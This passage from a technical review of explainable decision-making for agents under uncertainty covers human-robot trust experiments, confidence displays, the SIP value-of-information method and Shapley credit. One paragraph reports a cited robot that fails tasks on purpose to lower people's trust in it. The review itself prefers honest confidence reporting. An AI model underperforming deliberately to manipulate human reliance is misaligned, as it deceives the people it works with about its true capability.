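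| Recommendations followed | 74.2% | 77.0% | 81.5% | 84.6% |
| Trust in the robot's ability (1 to 7) | 4.31 | 4.28 | 6.07 | 6.15 |
| Self-reported understanding (1 to 7) | 3.66 | 4.46 | 5.71 | 5.51 |

Three readings and stated confidence each did significantly better than two readings or none on every measure except the share of recommendations followed. They did not differ significantly from each other. Two readings were no better than none for completing missions or making correct decisions.

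This happened because people could not always act on two sensor readings. When the robot declared a building safe and its camera reported no gunmen, people could not tell whether the building was empty or the camera had missed somebody. Even those who had worked out that the camera was broken did not know when they needed the gear, so their only safe option was to wear it every time. The microphone helped because it could pick up a suspicious conversation in a building that looked empty. Such a conversation also lowered the robot's belief that the building was safe, so its stated confidence reflected the conflict between camera and microphone in a single number.

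An explanation therefore helped only when it showed people when to overrule the robot. Explicit advice was not enough. The message with two readings included a sentence about the need for gear in dangerous buildings, and Wang and colleagues dropped that sentence from the two more successful versions because it was redundant.

The confidence figure helped even though the robot had already used its belief to choose a recommendation. If that belief had been accurate and the robot's rewards had matched the teammate's, the figure would have been useful only to someone with extra information. People had such information because they found out what was in each building after entering it, so they could learn that low figures tended to go with mistakes. Wang and colleagues suggest that a teammate might follow a rule such as ignoring the robot when its confidence is below 75%. This can work even if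 the percentages are inaccurate, provided that wrong recommendations come with lower figures than right ones.

When the robot was reliable, none of the explanations made a significant difference to any measure. Wang, Pynadath and Hill report further figures from the same experiment in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*. When the reliable robot stated its confidence, people succeeded in 94.7% of missions, compared with 77.4% when it gave no explanation, but they made correct decisions 87.8% of the time, compared with 93.4%. Each group had only 20 to 30 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit or harm. One plausible harm is that a fairly low percentage puts people off correct advice.

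### How far to trust the result

People rated their own understanding, and the ratings look inflated. Those who saw only a percentage felt they understood the robot's decision-making about as well as those who saw three sensor readings, although a percentage doesn't show how the robot arrived at it. People also reported understanding the reliable robot better than the unreliable one (5.98 versus 4.70), which suggests that the ratings partly reflect how well the missions went.

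All 18 people whom Wang and colleagues excluded for incomplete data were in groups that received explanations. If people who struggled with the explanations were more likely to give up, the remaining results would make the explanations look more helpful than they were. This probably does not explain the main finding. The group's papers give different counts of the people remaining in each condition, but the lowest are 18 for three readings and 19 for stated confidence, out of an intended 25 each. Even if every missing person had failed every mission, the success rates would have been about 67% and 74%, still above the 52.2% without an explanation.

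The timing of the comparison is a subtler weakness. Wang and colleagues first tested only two readings against no explanation, found little effect, and then added the other two conditions with new participants. They therefore compared the successful explanations with groups recruited earlier, and designed those explanations after seeing what had failed.

### A second test, with cadets

A later experiment avoided that problem by having each person work with every version of the robot. In *Is It My Looks?*, Wang, Pynadath and colleagues recruited 61 students at a US military academy for eight missions of 15 buildings each. The robot was right about 12 of the 15 buildings in every mission. In half of the missions it stated its confidence along with its recommendation, and in the others it gave only the recommendation.

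| | Recommendation only | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed | 89.3% | 78.9% |
| Correct decisions | 69% | 85.1% |
| Trust in the robot's ability (1 to 7) | 2.99 | 5.07 |
| Self-reported understanding (1 to 7) | 2.75 | 3.65 |
| Score for naming the faulty parts (0 to 1) | 0.414 | 0.275 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that cadets without an explanation trusted the robot too much, and that stated confidence brought their compliance close to the robot's 80% accuracy. But the figures suggest a somewhat different problem: cadets without an explanation mostly rejected correct recommendations. They were right 69% of the time, and would have been right 80% of the time if they had followed every recommendation. Since they rejected only 10.7% of recommendations, nearly all of those must have been correct. Cadets who were told the robot's confidence rejected 21.1%, or about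 13 wrong recommendations and 8 correct ones per 100 decisions, so they caught about two-thirds of its mistakes. Matching the compliance rate to the robot's accuracy would not have been enough by itself, because a person who rejected 20% of recommendations, all of them correct, would be right only 60% of the time.

The rules of the task also imply a sensible cut-off. Using gear took 40 seconds per building in total, and meeting danger without it added three minutes. If only time matters, gear is worthwhile when the chance of danger exceeds 40/180, or 22%. A cadet should therefore reject a declaration of "safe" if the robot's confidence in it is below 78%, assuming that confidence is accurate. Cadets could not realistically wear gear everywhere, because 15 buildings at 40 seconds each would use up the whole ten-minute limit.

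The last row of the table is the most worrying. The cadets felt they understood the robot better when it stated its confidence, but they were worse at identifying which parts needed repair. Wang and colleagues suggest that cadets without a confidence figure had to work out for themselves what was wrong with the robot. A confidence figure helps a person decide about the next building, but it does not show which sensor failed. Sensor readings are the natural choice for a person who has to fix the robot, although this experiment did not test them.

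A robot could also estimate whether its camera is broken. Wang and colleagues propose adding this possibility to the robot's model, so that each miss would lower its confidence in the camera. Suppose the robot starts with a 5% belief that the camera is broken. It expects a broken camera to miss every gunman and a working one to miss 30% of them. After one miss, its belief that the camera is broken rises to 15%, after two to 37%, and after three to 66%. The robot could then report a likely camera fault as well as lower confidence in its assessment of the building.

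### A robot trained by reinforcement learning

The same research group later replaced the planner with a robot trained by model-free reinforcement learning, which has no explicit model of the environment from which to compute a belief. In *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023), the robot represented its current policy as a decision tree and explained its recommendation by turning the path through the tree into a sentence about the relevant sensor readings. When an outcome led it to update its policy, it could also describe what had changed in the tree.

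About 150 people searched 45 buildings with this robot. Explaining only the decision was not significantly better than giving no explanation. People who also heard what the robot had learned followed more of its recommendations and made more correct decisions than either other group. The extra compliance seemed to come mainly from advice to leave the gear off.

This fits the earlier finding, because after a mistake a person needs to know whether the robot will repeat it. The learning message could state that the robot would give the same recommendation if it received the same readings again. In the cadet experiment, by contrast, some robots acknowledged their mistakes and promised to update their algorithms after the mission. This made no significant difference to any measure, and the cadets never saw those robots change.

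### Trust follows results

People's trust in an agent depends heavily on how well they do themselves, so more trust doesn't by itself show that an explanation is good. Wang, Pynadath and colleagues, in *The Dynamics of Human-Agent Trust with POMDP-Generated Explanations*, studied 105 people who had worked with the unreliable scouting robot. By the third mission, trust correlated at 0.54 with people's own correct decisions, but at only 0.28 with how often they followed the robot. The people who reported the most trust had ignored a wrong recommendation and then followed the correct one that came next.

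Gurney and colleagues found a similar pattern in people's ratings of the robot's benevolence. Each additional correct choice went with a rise of about 0.1 on a seven-point scale, even after they controlled for the version of the robot and how often each person had followed it. The robot had behaved no more kindly, so a higher trust rating may mean only that the explanation helped people succeed.

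*Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) analysed the planner, cadet and reinforcement-learning experiments and found that people's first decision predicted their later compliance better than a questionnaire about their general willingness to trust. In the reinforcement-learning experiment, people who followed the first recommendation followed later ones about 12 percentage points more often, while people who scored as more trusting followed fewer. Such questionnaires are therefore not much help in deciding who needs an explanation. An agent could instead watch people's early choices and explain more to someone who keeps rejecting good advice.

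People can trust a robot too much. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) treats a person's trust as a hidden state in the robot's POMDP. In its table-clearing task, the robot sometimes adjusted that trust by failing on purpose, because this gave the best team performance. Where a robot can state its confidence honestly, doing so seems a better way to discourage excessive reliance than failing on purpose.

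### Numbers or words

When designing their templates, Wang and colleagues drew on research into how people understand risk. One survey they cite found that people prefer to receive probabilities as numbers, because numbers are accurate, but use words when telling others. In a study of medical decisions, people did better with percentages than with frequencies such as "2 out of 3", yet said they preferred words. Another study found that people gave numbers less weight when anecdotal evidence accompanied them. The same could happen when a robot gives its confidence together with its readings, since "a suspicious conversation" is more vivid than "67%".

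In the scouting experiment, three readings in words worked about as well as one number, but the two messages contained different information, so the result does not show whether words or numbers work better. A fair test would describe the same belief as "78%" to one group and as "probably" to another.

In Tiger, "probably on the left" covers beliefs that call for different actions. Written summaries have the same problem, as do agents that label their written beliefs "probable" or "possible". A verbal scale is safe only if its boundaries fall where the best action changes, which is at a belief of 0.909 in the one-shot game. If the penalty for meeting the tiger were smaller, that boundary would be lower and the scale would have to change. A number, with a word added for people who find it easier to read, is the better default because people with different stakes can apply their own cut-offs.

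Neither form distinguishes a belief based on no evidence from one based on conflicting evidence. Wang and colleagues note that probability and confidence are generally different concepts, but they use probability to approximate confidence. A Tiger agent has a belief of 0.5 before it hears anything, and again after three sounds from each side. If its model is correct, it should act the same way in both situations. But a three-three split would occur only about 4% of the time if the agent's hearing were 85% accurate, compared with 24% if it were 65% accurate. A person who saw the six sounds might therefore doubt the agent's hearing, but would have no reason to if they saw only "50%".

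### When the belief comes from a trained network

Engineers can still read a trained network's latest observation and measure how often its sensors fail. The other templates are harder to fill. An ordinary network does not store the probability needed for "I am 67% confident", so developers have to get it from a probe or from an output trained to provide it. Giving the chance of injury requires predicting outcomes, which an agent that learns only action values does not do. The reward sentence needs a separate value for each goal, which developers can get if they train the network to keep those values apart.

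An agent can be sure what to do without knowing the hidden state, so its action probabilities can't substitute for the missing belief. If a Tiger agent displayed "99% confident" just before walking away, the number would refer to its choice of action, but a reader would probably take it as a statement about the tiger.

A probe's figure also needs careful wording. For the Tiger agent that overestimates its hearing, a well-fitted probe gives a 0.775 probability that the tiger is on the left after two sounds from the left, although the agent acts on 0.970. The probe's figure is the useful one for someone deciding whether to follow the agent through the right door, but calling it the agent's belief would mislead someone trying to predict what the agent will do. It would be more accurate to write "the evidence so far suggests 78%".

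Whatever its source, the confidence figure needs a calibration check before anyone relies on it. Of the buildings a robot declares safe with 80% confidence, about 80% should turn out to be safe. The check should cover the conditions in which people will use the robot, because calibration can worsen in new ones. Xiao's agent judged its chance of being right much less accurately under heavier noise than in familiar conditions. If that happens in use, a rule such as "ignore the robot below 78%" could send people into danger, even if it had worked well throughout testing.

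The decision-tree method needs no confidence figure, but it suits the scouting robot partly because the sensor readings for one building are enough to explain a recommendation. For an agent with a long memory, the tree would also have to refer to what the agent remembers, and most people would not understand a branch on an unlabelled memory value. People may also prefer another format even when the tree is readable. *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* reports that people found explanations in ordinary language more usable, but predicted a reinforcement learning agent's behaviour better from a decision tree.

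## Showing how missing information changed the agent's behaviour

A confidence figure shows how sure an agent is, but not whether its uncertainty changed what it did. A car that waits at a junction may be unsure about the traffic, or it may be sure that another car is coming. An engineer can tell these cases apart by working out what the car would have done if it had known where the traffic was. Mahmud and colleagues built a method on this idea, called *Sequential Information Probing* (SIP). They designed it for planners that compute a belief and added a version for agents trained by deep reinforcement learning.

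### A second world with the answers visible

SIP needs a POMDP whose states consist of separate *features*, such as whether a lane is clear or a light is green. The engineer makes a copy of the POMDP, the *mirror world*, where the only difference is that the agent sees the true values of some chosen features. The agent enters the mirror world with its current belief and acts there for a few steps. It then returns to the original world, where it keeps what it has learned but is no longer shown the true values. The engineer compares its expected reward and actions with those of an agent that stayed in the original world, then repeats the comparison for other combinations of features.

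The number of steps matters because some behaviour makes sense only if the agent will keep receiving the information. The unaided car waits at the junction and then turns right onto the slower route, because on the faster one it would lose track of the traffic inside the junction. Stopping there to look again is risky.

If the car can see the traffic for one step, it no longer has to wait for a better estimate, so it sometimes turns right at once. It still takes the slower route, because it would lose sight of the traffic again inside the junction. If the car can see the traffic for several steps, it can enter the junction, check whether the way ahead is clear, and either go straight on or turn off. An engineer who tried only one step would see that the missing information delays the car, but not that it also determines the route.

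### The reward lost by not knowing

The first of SIP's two measures is a multi-step value of information. For a belief $b$, a set of features $F$ and $K$ steps of help, it is

$$\mathrm{VoI}(b,F,K) = \sum_s b(s)\,V_{F,s}(b,K) \;-\; V(b)$$

Here $V(b)$ is the agent's expected reward without help, and $V_{F,s}(b,K)$ is its expected reward if the true state is $s$ and the features in $F$ are visible for the next $K$ steps. The sum averages over the possible states because nobody knows the true one when the car is on the road. With one decision left and every feature visible, the formula is the same as the one-decision formula used for flagging.

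In the ordinary Tiger game with two decisions left, no discounting, and a belief of 0.5, the unaided agent does best by listening twice, for a total of −2. If it sees the tiger's position for one step, it can open the treasure door for 10. The tiger then moves to a random door, so the agent listens with its last action and finishes with 9. The value of one step of information is therefore 11. With two steps of information, the agent collects the treasure twice and finishes with 20, so the value is 22. The second step is useful only because the tiger moves, since the agent would remember an unchanging fact after seeing it once.

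Mahmud and colleagues also give an upper limit for this measure, so that users can convert it to a scale from 0 to 1 and compare problems. The printed limit can be too low because it uses QMDP, which normally means averaging the Q-values of the fully visible problem over the belief and then picking a single action. In one-shot Tiger at a belief of 0.5, this gives a limit of 0, although learning the tiger's position is worth 10. Averaging the best value in each possible state gives the right limit.

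### Separating information-seeking from goal-seeking

The value of information describes a situation, not any particular thing the agent did in it. For that, SIP has a second measure, the *influence of information*, which compares how likely the observed actions are with and without the extra facts:

$$\mathrm{IoI} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \log_2 \frac{\pi(a_t \mid b_t)}{\pi_F(a_t \mid b_t^F)}\right]$$

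The numerator is the probability that the original agent takes action $a_t$, and the denominator is the probability that the informed agent takes it, using the belief $b_t^F$ it has after seeing the features in $F$. The average is over the hidden states that fit what the agent observed. A positive result means the behaviour becomes less likely once the agent is informed, with one bit corresponding to a halving of the probability.

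An agent that always picks its best action gives every other action a probability of zero, which would make some of these ratios infinite. Mahmud and colleagues therefore assume that the agent takes some other action with a small probability $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and Tiger's three actions, the best action has probability 0.9 and each of the others has probability 0.05.

In the endless game, an agent with a belief of 0.5 listens. An agent that could see the tiger would open a door instead, so the probability of listening falls from 0.9 to 0.05 and the influence is 4.2 bits. After two sounds from the left, the agent opens the right door. An informed agent would do the same 97% of the time and open the other door 3% of the time, so the influence is only 0.13 bits. The agent listened to gain information and opened the door mostly to reach its goal. These values depend on $\varepsilon$.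 With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the influence of listening would be 7.6 bits, so only results that use the same $\varepsilon$ can be compared fairly.

A positive influence means that a lack of information caused the behaviour, which can be caution as well as a search for information. In one-shot Tiger, the agent at a belief of 0.5 walks away and learns nothing by doing so. Walking away also scores 4.2 bits, because an informed agent would open a door. The car's right turn has a positive influence too, because it becomes less likely with several steps of information, even though the car turns to avoid a risk and not to see more.

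An engineer could separate the two by also measuring how much each action is expected to change the belief. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* discusses one such measure, epistemic value, which some agents include in their objective to encourage exploration. Listening once at a belief of 0.5 reduces the belief's entropy from 1 bit to 0.61, while walking away leaves it unchanged. An action that scores well on both measures is a good candidate for information-seeking.

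### Three ways to provide the information

Mahmud and colleagues offer three variants of SIP, which differ in how long the information lasts and whether the agent plans for it.

| Variant | How long the agent sees the features | Does it plan for this? | Main computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed | Exactly $K$ steps | Yes | A new policy for a model with $K+1$ copies of every state |
| Probabilistic | Each further step has probability $\lambda$ | Yes | A new policy for a model with two copies of every state |
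| Myopic | Exactly $K$ steps | No, it keeps its original policy | No new policy, but repeated simulation to estimate values |

The guaranteed variant needs extra copies of each state to count down the remaining steps. For the largest driving model tested, with 36 states, six guaranteed steps require 252 states, while the probabilistic variant always requires 72. Planning time for the guaranteed variant also grows faster than linearly with $K$, though this may be acceptable because the planning happens before the agent is in use. The myopic variant avoids this planning but has to run simulations whenever somebody wants a value.

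The car drove into the junction and continued straight on only in the guaranteed variant. In the tests, the probabilistic variant had $\lambda = 0.85$, which gives more than six steps of information on average. But at each step there was a 15% chance that the information would stop, possibly while the car was in the junction. The myopic car never expects to see anything extra on the next step, so it has no reason to enter either. The value of information in the myopic variant can't be higher than in the guaranteed variant, because an agent that plans for the information could always choose to act as the myopic one does.

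The guaranteed variant suits an engineer deciding whether to add a permanent sensor, and the probabilistic variant suits a sensor or radio link that may cut out. The myopic variant with a single step is closest to the case of a person who answers one unexpected question. The choice of variant can change the explanation considerably. In the pedestrian model, the guaranteed and myopic variants ranked the features by value very differently. The rank correlation was only 0.19, so about 60% of feature pairs were in the same order in both rankings, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

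### Dividing the value between several facts

Several missing facts may matter together, so SIP divides their total value among them using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff. SIP calculates how much each fact adds when it becomes visible, and averages this over every order in which the facts could be revealed.

Suppose that revealing fact A alone is worth 2, revealing B alone is worth 5, and revealing both is worth 10. A adds 2 if it comes first and 5 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 3.5. B adds 5 if it comes first and 8 if it comes second, so its share is 6.5. The shares always add up to the total, which is the main reason Mahmud and colleagues chose this rule.

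The Shapley shares do not show what a person would gain by supplying one fact. Suppose a one-shot Tiger agent has a belief of 0.5, and the door without the tiger hides either the treasure or, equally often, a snake worth −20. If the agent learns only where the tiger is, opening the other door has an expected reward of −5, so it still walks away. If it learns only that there is a treasure, it still doesn't know which door to avoid. Each fact alone is worth 0 and both together are worth 5, so each gets a share of 2.5. An agent that used these shares to decide whether to ask a single question would ask one that could not help. When either of two facts would be enough, the shares instead understate what one answer would provide, because each fact gets only half the value. To choose a question, a developer should look at the value of each fact alone, and of useful pairs, before that value is divided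 into shares.

### A version for trained networks

When the hidden state is continuous, or the agent has learned from a simulator, there may be no table of probabilities for building the mirror world. In these cases, Mahmud and colleagues use Meta-CDQL, an algorithm based on deep Q-learning, which trains a neural network to estimate Q-values. Given the trained agent, Meta-CDQL trains a second network that can receive extra facts.

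Each round of training starts by running the original agent to reach a realistic situation. The algorithm then picks a random set of features, reveals them in the simulator for as long as the chosen variant allows, and trains the second network on what follows. Because the set changes from round to round, one network learns to handle every set of features. Extra training terms push the second network to match the original agent's Q-values and internal memory when no features are visible. Without these terms, a difference between the two networks could come from the additional training instead of the revealed features.

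They reduce this problem but don't remove it. Across the four driving models, the second network predicted the original agent's actions 91% to 99% of the time with the term that matches Q-values, and 88% to 97% of the time without it. Developers can run a simple check themselves. The value of revealing nothing should be zero, so any other result is an error.

The algorithm also needs a way to generate hidden states that fit the agent's history, so it can average over them. A planner's belief provides this directly. For a trained network with an unlabelled memory, someone has to train a separate model to generate the states, much like fitting a probe, and any errors in that model affect the explanation.

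### Results on four driving models

Mahmud and colleagues tested SIP on small POMDPs of a self-driving car making a left turn across traffic, crossing a junction, dealing with an oncoming car at a traffic light, and meeting a pedestrian. To see whether explanations were repeatable, they redid the preliminary calculations 30 times and measured how much the results varied. Their consistency score is the negative logarithm of the average squared deviation, so higher is better. These are the results for the guaranteed variant:

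| Driving model | States | Correlation between value and influence | Consistency of value with a planner | Consistency of value with Meta-CDQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn | 12 | 0.88 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Junction | 12 | 0.48 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Traffic light | 24 | 0.78 | 8.2 | 1.3 |
| Pedestrian | 36 | 0.53 | 8.2 | 1.1 |

If the logarithms are natural, the typical deviation was about twice as large with Meta-CDQL as with the planner in the first two models, and more than 30 times as large in the two larger ones. Mahmud and colleagues suggest averaging several trained networks. If the networks' errors were independent, averaging ten would cut the deviation to about a third, but it would still be roughly ten times the planner's in the larger models.

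Consistency is also a weak test, because a method can give the same wrong answer every time. The myopic variant scored infinitely well on influence only because it trains no new policy.

The correlations show that the value of information, calculated at the start of a piece of behaviour, helps predict which features will influence that behaviour. The value of information is therefore useful for live displays, where the behaviour has yet to happen. However, both measures come from the same models, so their agreement doesn't confirm that the models describe a real car correctly.

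### Question marks on a real car

Mahmud and colleagues also installed SIP in a real self-driving car and tested it in a city with a safety driver. The car divides its decisions among about 20 small POMDPs, each covering one interaction, such as with a pedestrian or a traffic light. On the developers' screen, a question mark appears over each object, and its brightness shows how much the car would gain by knowing more about that object. The system produced ten explanations per second for each POMDP.

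In the example, a car stops at a red light. The light's state is certain, so the display shows no question mark over it. When the light turns green, the car stays still for a moment, and a bright question mark appears over the light because the car is still uncertain whether it has changed. A fainter one appears over an oncoming vehicle, which will matter once the car has passed the light. A developer can see that uncertainty about the signal caused the delay. Developers can also use the display for debugging, by looking for objects that should matter but have no question mark, or irrelevant objects that have one.

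A missing question mark may mean that the car already knows the fact, that the fact makes no difference, or that the POMDP doesn't include it. The mark's brightness also depends on the car's own belief, so it can mislead when that belief is wrong. For example, a one-shot Tiger agent might take its hearing to be 85% accurate when it is only 65% accurate. After two sounds from the left, it would calculate that learning the tiger's position was worth 3.3, but learning it would actually improve the agent's result by 24.7 on average. Its question mark would therefore be too faint.

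### Giving credit to what the agent did see

SIP reveals facts that the agent lacks, while a larger group of methods hides facts that it has, to find out which ones it relied on. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) presents a general version called SVERL, which divides credit among the observed features for three things: the action the agent chose, the reward it can expect as a result, and a prediction of that reward.

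Information's effect on an agent's behaviour can differ from its effect on the agent's reward. In one example, a vehicle follows road signs that show an arrow and a distance. At the first junction, both turnings lead to the goal by equally long routes, so the sign affects which way the vehicle turns but not its reward. At the second junction, a wrong turn leads off the map, so the sign affects both the turn and the reward.

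A Tiger agent's behaviour can be explained by the features it observed or by those hidden from it. Suppose a one-shot agent, which always hears two sounds before choosing a door, hears both from the left and opens the right door. It opens that door in 37% of all games, so hearing these two sounds raises the probability by 63 percentage points, to 100%. SVERL would attribute half of this increase to each sound, which is the result a person needs to check the agent's evidence. SIP would show that not knowing where the tiger is lowers the agent's expected reward by 3.3, which is more useful to someone who could supply the tiger's location.

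A trained policy has no defined response to an incomplete input, so hiding a feature from it is difficult. *ReShap* (2026) warns that simply masking features can create situations unlike any the agent has met, which makes the credit unreliable. Beechey and colleagues instead average the agent's choices over the situations it visits that match the visible features. This method can credit a feature the agent does not use. On the vehicle's route, each arrow always appears with the same distance, so the distance gets half the credit for the turn although the vehicle follows only the arrow. SIP has a similar property, because revealing one hidden fact also changes the agent's belief about any facts that usually go with it. Beechey and colleagues caution that Shapley values do not reveal causes or the agent's internal reasoning.

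### Cost and evidence from people

SIP requires a POMDP or a simulator in which an engineer can reveal the hidden features. Computing an exact Shapley split also requires the value of every subset of features, and there are 16 subsets for four features and more than a million for 20. With a planner, each subset requires a new policy. Dividing the driving task into small POMDPs reduces the number of subsets, but the split then cannot show that a fact about one object matters only in combination with a fact about an object in another POMDP.

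Learned approximations have eased the same problem for SVERL. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train one network to predict how the agent would act with some features hidden, and another to predict the Shapley values directly. The networks needed about the same amount of training on versions of the code-breaking game Mastermind with 24, 30 and 36 features. They could check accuracy only on much smaller problems, where exact values are available. A similar network could produce SIP's final split, but the developer would still have to work out how an informed agent would behave, a step SVERL does not require.

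In *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity*, Strauss, Sotirakis and colleagues (2026) propose estimating the value of information from recorded runs by masking parts of the agent's history and predicting how well it could choose from what remains. This would avoid collecting new runs for each set of facts. Their rule for sharing credit differs from Shapley's. If two observations are useful only together, both get credit for the joint gain, and if several repeat the same information, the earliest gets the credit. They intend this for training agents and have not yet implemented the estimator.

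Mahmud and colleagues leave user studies to future work, so there is no direct evidence that SIP helps anyone understand or improve an agent. They cite earlier studies in which people preferred explanations based on expected reward, but the agents in those studies could see the full state.

The closest evidence comes from one-off decisions. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports an online experiment in which people made decisions with help from an AI model. One group saw a standard Shapley explanation of the model's prediction. A second group also saw which features made the prediction useful beyond what human decisions already reflected. Compared with people working without AI, the second group reduced their errors more than the first. This supports combining the value of information with Shapley values,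 but Guo and colleagues measure that value against what the person already uses, whereas SIP measures it against what the agent believes. For example, a passenger who can see that the light is green learns nothing about the light from the question mark over it, but may learn why the car has not moved.

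## Explaining a choice to someone who saw something different

After Kraske and colleagues' search-and-rescue robot finds its target, the user may draw a path that would have earned a reward of 334 instead of 270 and ask why the robot didn't take it. One could reply that the robot didn't know where the target was, but that would excuse any route, however bad. It is better to compare the two routes using only what the robot knew when it set out.

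### Comparing two plans over every possible hidden state

A contrastive explanation compares the agent's choice with a named alternative, the *foil*. As *BXRL* (2026) points out, the foil determines which causes explain the choice. Suppose an agent in the Tiger problem has heard one sound from the left and listens again. If someone asks why it didn't open the right door, the explanation is that there was still a 15% chance of meeting the tiger there. If they ask about the left door, the explanation is the sound it heard. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), which concerns agents programmed with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, uses the foil to filter a longer explanation. It also suggests that someone who asks "why X and not F?" is pointing to the first action that surprised them.

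Kraske and colleagues turn the user's drawing into a list of moves and compare it with the robot's policy by their *feature expectations*. A feature is something the reward depends on, such as finding the target or visiting a cell the user cares about. The function $\phi(s,a)$ lists a 1 for each feature that is present and a 0 for each that is not. The feature expectation of a policy $\pi$, starting from belief $b_0$, is

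$$\mu^\pi(b_0) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \sum_s b_t(s)\,\phi(s,a_t)\Big]$$

A policy's expected reward depends on how often each feature is likely to occur, with later occurrences counting for less. Multiplying this discounted frequency by the feature's reward, then adding the results for all features, gives the expected reward.

| Feature | Reward | Robot's policy | User's path |
|---|---|---|---|
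| Finding the target | 500 | 0.731 | 0.296 |
| Visiting the cell of interest | 3 | 0.036 | 0.684 |
| Expected reward | | 366 | 150 |

The user's path is better by 64 for the target's actual location but worse by 216 on average over all the places the target might have been.

The entries in the table are discounted, so they are not probabilities. The published figures fit a five-by-five grid and a discount factor of 0.95, with the user's path reaching the target in 8 moves and the robot in 12. The user's path crosses 9 of the 25 cells, so it would find the target 36% of the time. The robot must succeed at least 73% of the time, because discounting can only lower its published figure. Kraske and colleagues suggest telling the user that the robot finds the target about twice as often, which is fair and may understate the robot's advantage.

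Keeping frequencies separate from rewards also helps to identify why the user disagrees with the robot's choice. The user's path would beat this policy only if the reward for the cell of interest were more than about 336, or two-thirds of the reward for the target. If the user thinks the cell is that important, they disagree with the goals set by the robot's reward and can change it. Otherwise, they were probably relying on hindsight.

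The same comparison works in Tiger. Someone who knows that the tiger is on the left may ask why the agent didn't open the right door at once. If the game ends after one door, listening until one side leads by two sounds earns an average of 4.0 (9.7 from the treasure, minus 3.0 for the tiger and 2.7 for listening), while opening the right door at once earns an average of −45.

Feature expectations don't always explain a choice on their own. In a second example, the user asks why the robot skipped a valuable cell, and the entry for that cell is 0 under both plans. The robot can't reach the cell because its battery lasts 12 moves and the run ends when the robot has just enough charge left to return to its starting point. Kraske and colleagues had to add this explanation from their own knowledge of the problem.

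The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the user, because it treats the drawn path as a fixed list of moves. The robot's sensor can detect the target from a neighbouring cell, and a person following the path would presumably leave it if that happened. Kraske and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that future methods let the user's plan react to observations. They left the translation into plain language for later and did not test the explanations on users.

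Their robot plans with an explicit belief. For a trained network, a developer could estimate the same frequencies by running both plans many times in a simulator, drawing the target's location from a belief at the start of each run.

### Choosing what to tell a person, and when

An agent can also volunteer information. Chitnis, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2018), in *Learning What Information to Give in Partially Observed Domains*, consider a robot that searches a site its human teammate cannot see. At each step, the robot may send the teammate one fact and the probability it assigns to that fact. The search takes priority, so the robot never changes its route just to have something to report.

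The person scores each message by how much it reduces the *weighted entropy* of their belief, $-\sum_i w_i\,p_i \ln p_i$, where the weights $w_i$ are higher for the possibilities they care about. In one example, a location holds one of four types of object, all equally likely at first, with weights of 10, 5, 1 and 1. The robot rules out the third type and says nothing, because the news would reduce the weighted entropy by only 0.03. It then rules out the first type, and reporting this reduces the weighted entropy by 3.3. Finally, it identifies the object as the second type, and reporting that reduces it by another 2.6.

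Whether the robot should send one message or two depends on how the person's score grows with the reduction. If the score is the logarithm of the reduction, two messages score 2.15 in total, while a single message at the end scores 1.77. If the score is the square, a single message scores 34.8 and two score only about 18. The robot can learn the weights and the shape of the score from the person's ratings by occasionally sending random facts. In simulations, it also adapted when those preferences changed.

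The method assumes that the robot knows what the person believed at the start and how they update that belief, and that the person learns about the site only from the robot. These assumptions are a poor fit for people who have seen something for themselves. Chitnis and colleagues say the robot could instead treat the unknown parts of the person's belief as hidden state, but they don't work out this case.

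The score also rewards certainty, whether or not it is justified. Suppose a person is 99% sure that the tiger is on the right, while an agent that has heard two sounds from the left is 97% sure that it is on the left. If the person adopts the agent's estimate, as the method assumes, the ordinary entropy of their belief rises from 0.08 to 0.20 bits, so the agent would lose points for correcting a serious mistake.

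A trigger based on disagreement avoids this problem. Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Justification for Enabling Explainable Decision Support in Human-Robot Teaming*, studied a game in which drones scan a maze for buried treasure and recommend a path to a human player. The recommendation can change suddenly when new readings arrive, and a player who hasn't seen the readings may ignore it. The system therefore offers a justification when the value of doing so exceeds the burden of reading it. That value is

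$$\max\big(w_1 D,\;\; w_2 T,\;\; w_3 D + w_4 T\big)$$

Here $D$ is the difference between the reward the system expects from its recommendation and the reward the player expects from their own plan. $T$ measures how much the two paths differ, with differences close to the player counting for more. The designer tunes the weights and the burden. Luebbers and colleagues base the formula on value-of-information theory, but it measures how surprising the advice is likely to be, not how much better the player would do after hearing the reason.

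In a test of the timing, ten graduate students watched recordings of the game and rated how useful a justification would be at various moments. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating was 2.34 when the system justified itself every turn, 2.74 when it did every fourth turn, and 4.16 when it used the formula. The last two strategies gave the same number of justifications, so the difference between their ratings came from the timing. However, the students only watched the game and did not play it.

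The system can't observe the player's plan, so it assumes the player still intends to follow the last advice they received. It would miss a disagreement caused by something the player had noticed.

A second study, with 91 players, compared two kinds of justification. One compared outcomes, such as the average number of treasures a player would find on the new path and on the old one. The other showed the drones' probabilities of finding treasure on the map, before and after the change.

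| | Outcomes compared | Probabilities shown | No justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice followed, all turns | 83.1% | 73.0% | 70.5% |
| Advice followed when a justification was due | 55.5% | 44.9% | 48.5% |
| Treasures found | 8.9 | 7.4 | 6.3 |
| Seconds per move | 1.35 | 2.06 | 1.90 |
| Trust (1 to 7) | 4.05 | 5.03 | 4.87 |

Players who saw outcomes found significantly more treasure than either of the other groups, but trusted the drones significantly less than players who saw probabilities. In the scouting experiments, trust mostly rose with people's success, so the link between trust and success evidently depends on the kind of explanation. The second row of the table shows that on turns when the advice had just changed, neither kind of justification made a significant difference compared with none.

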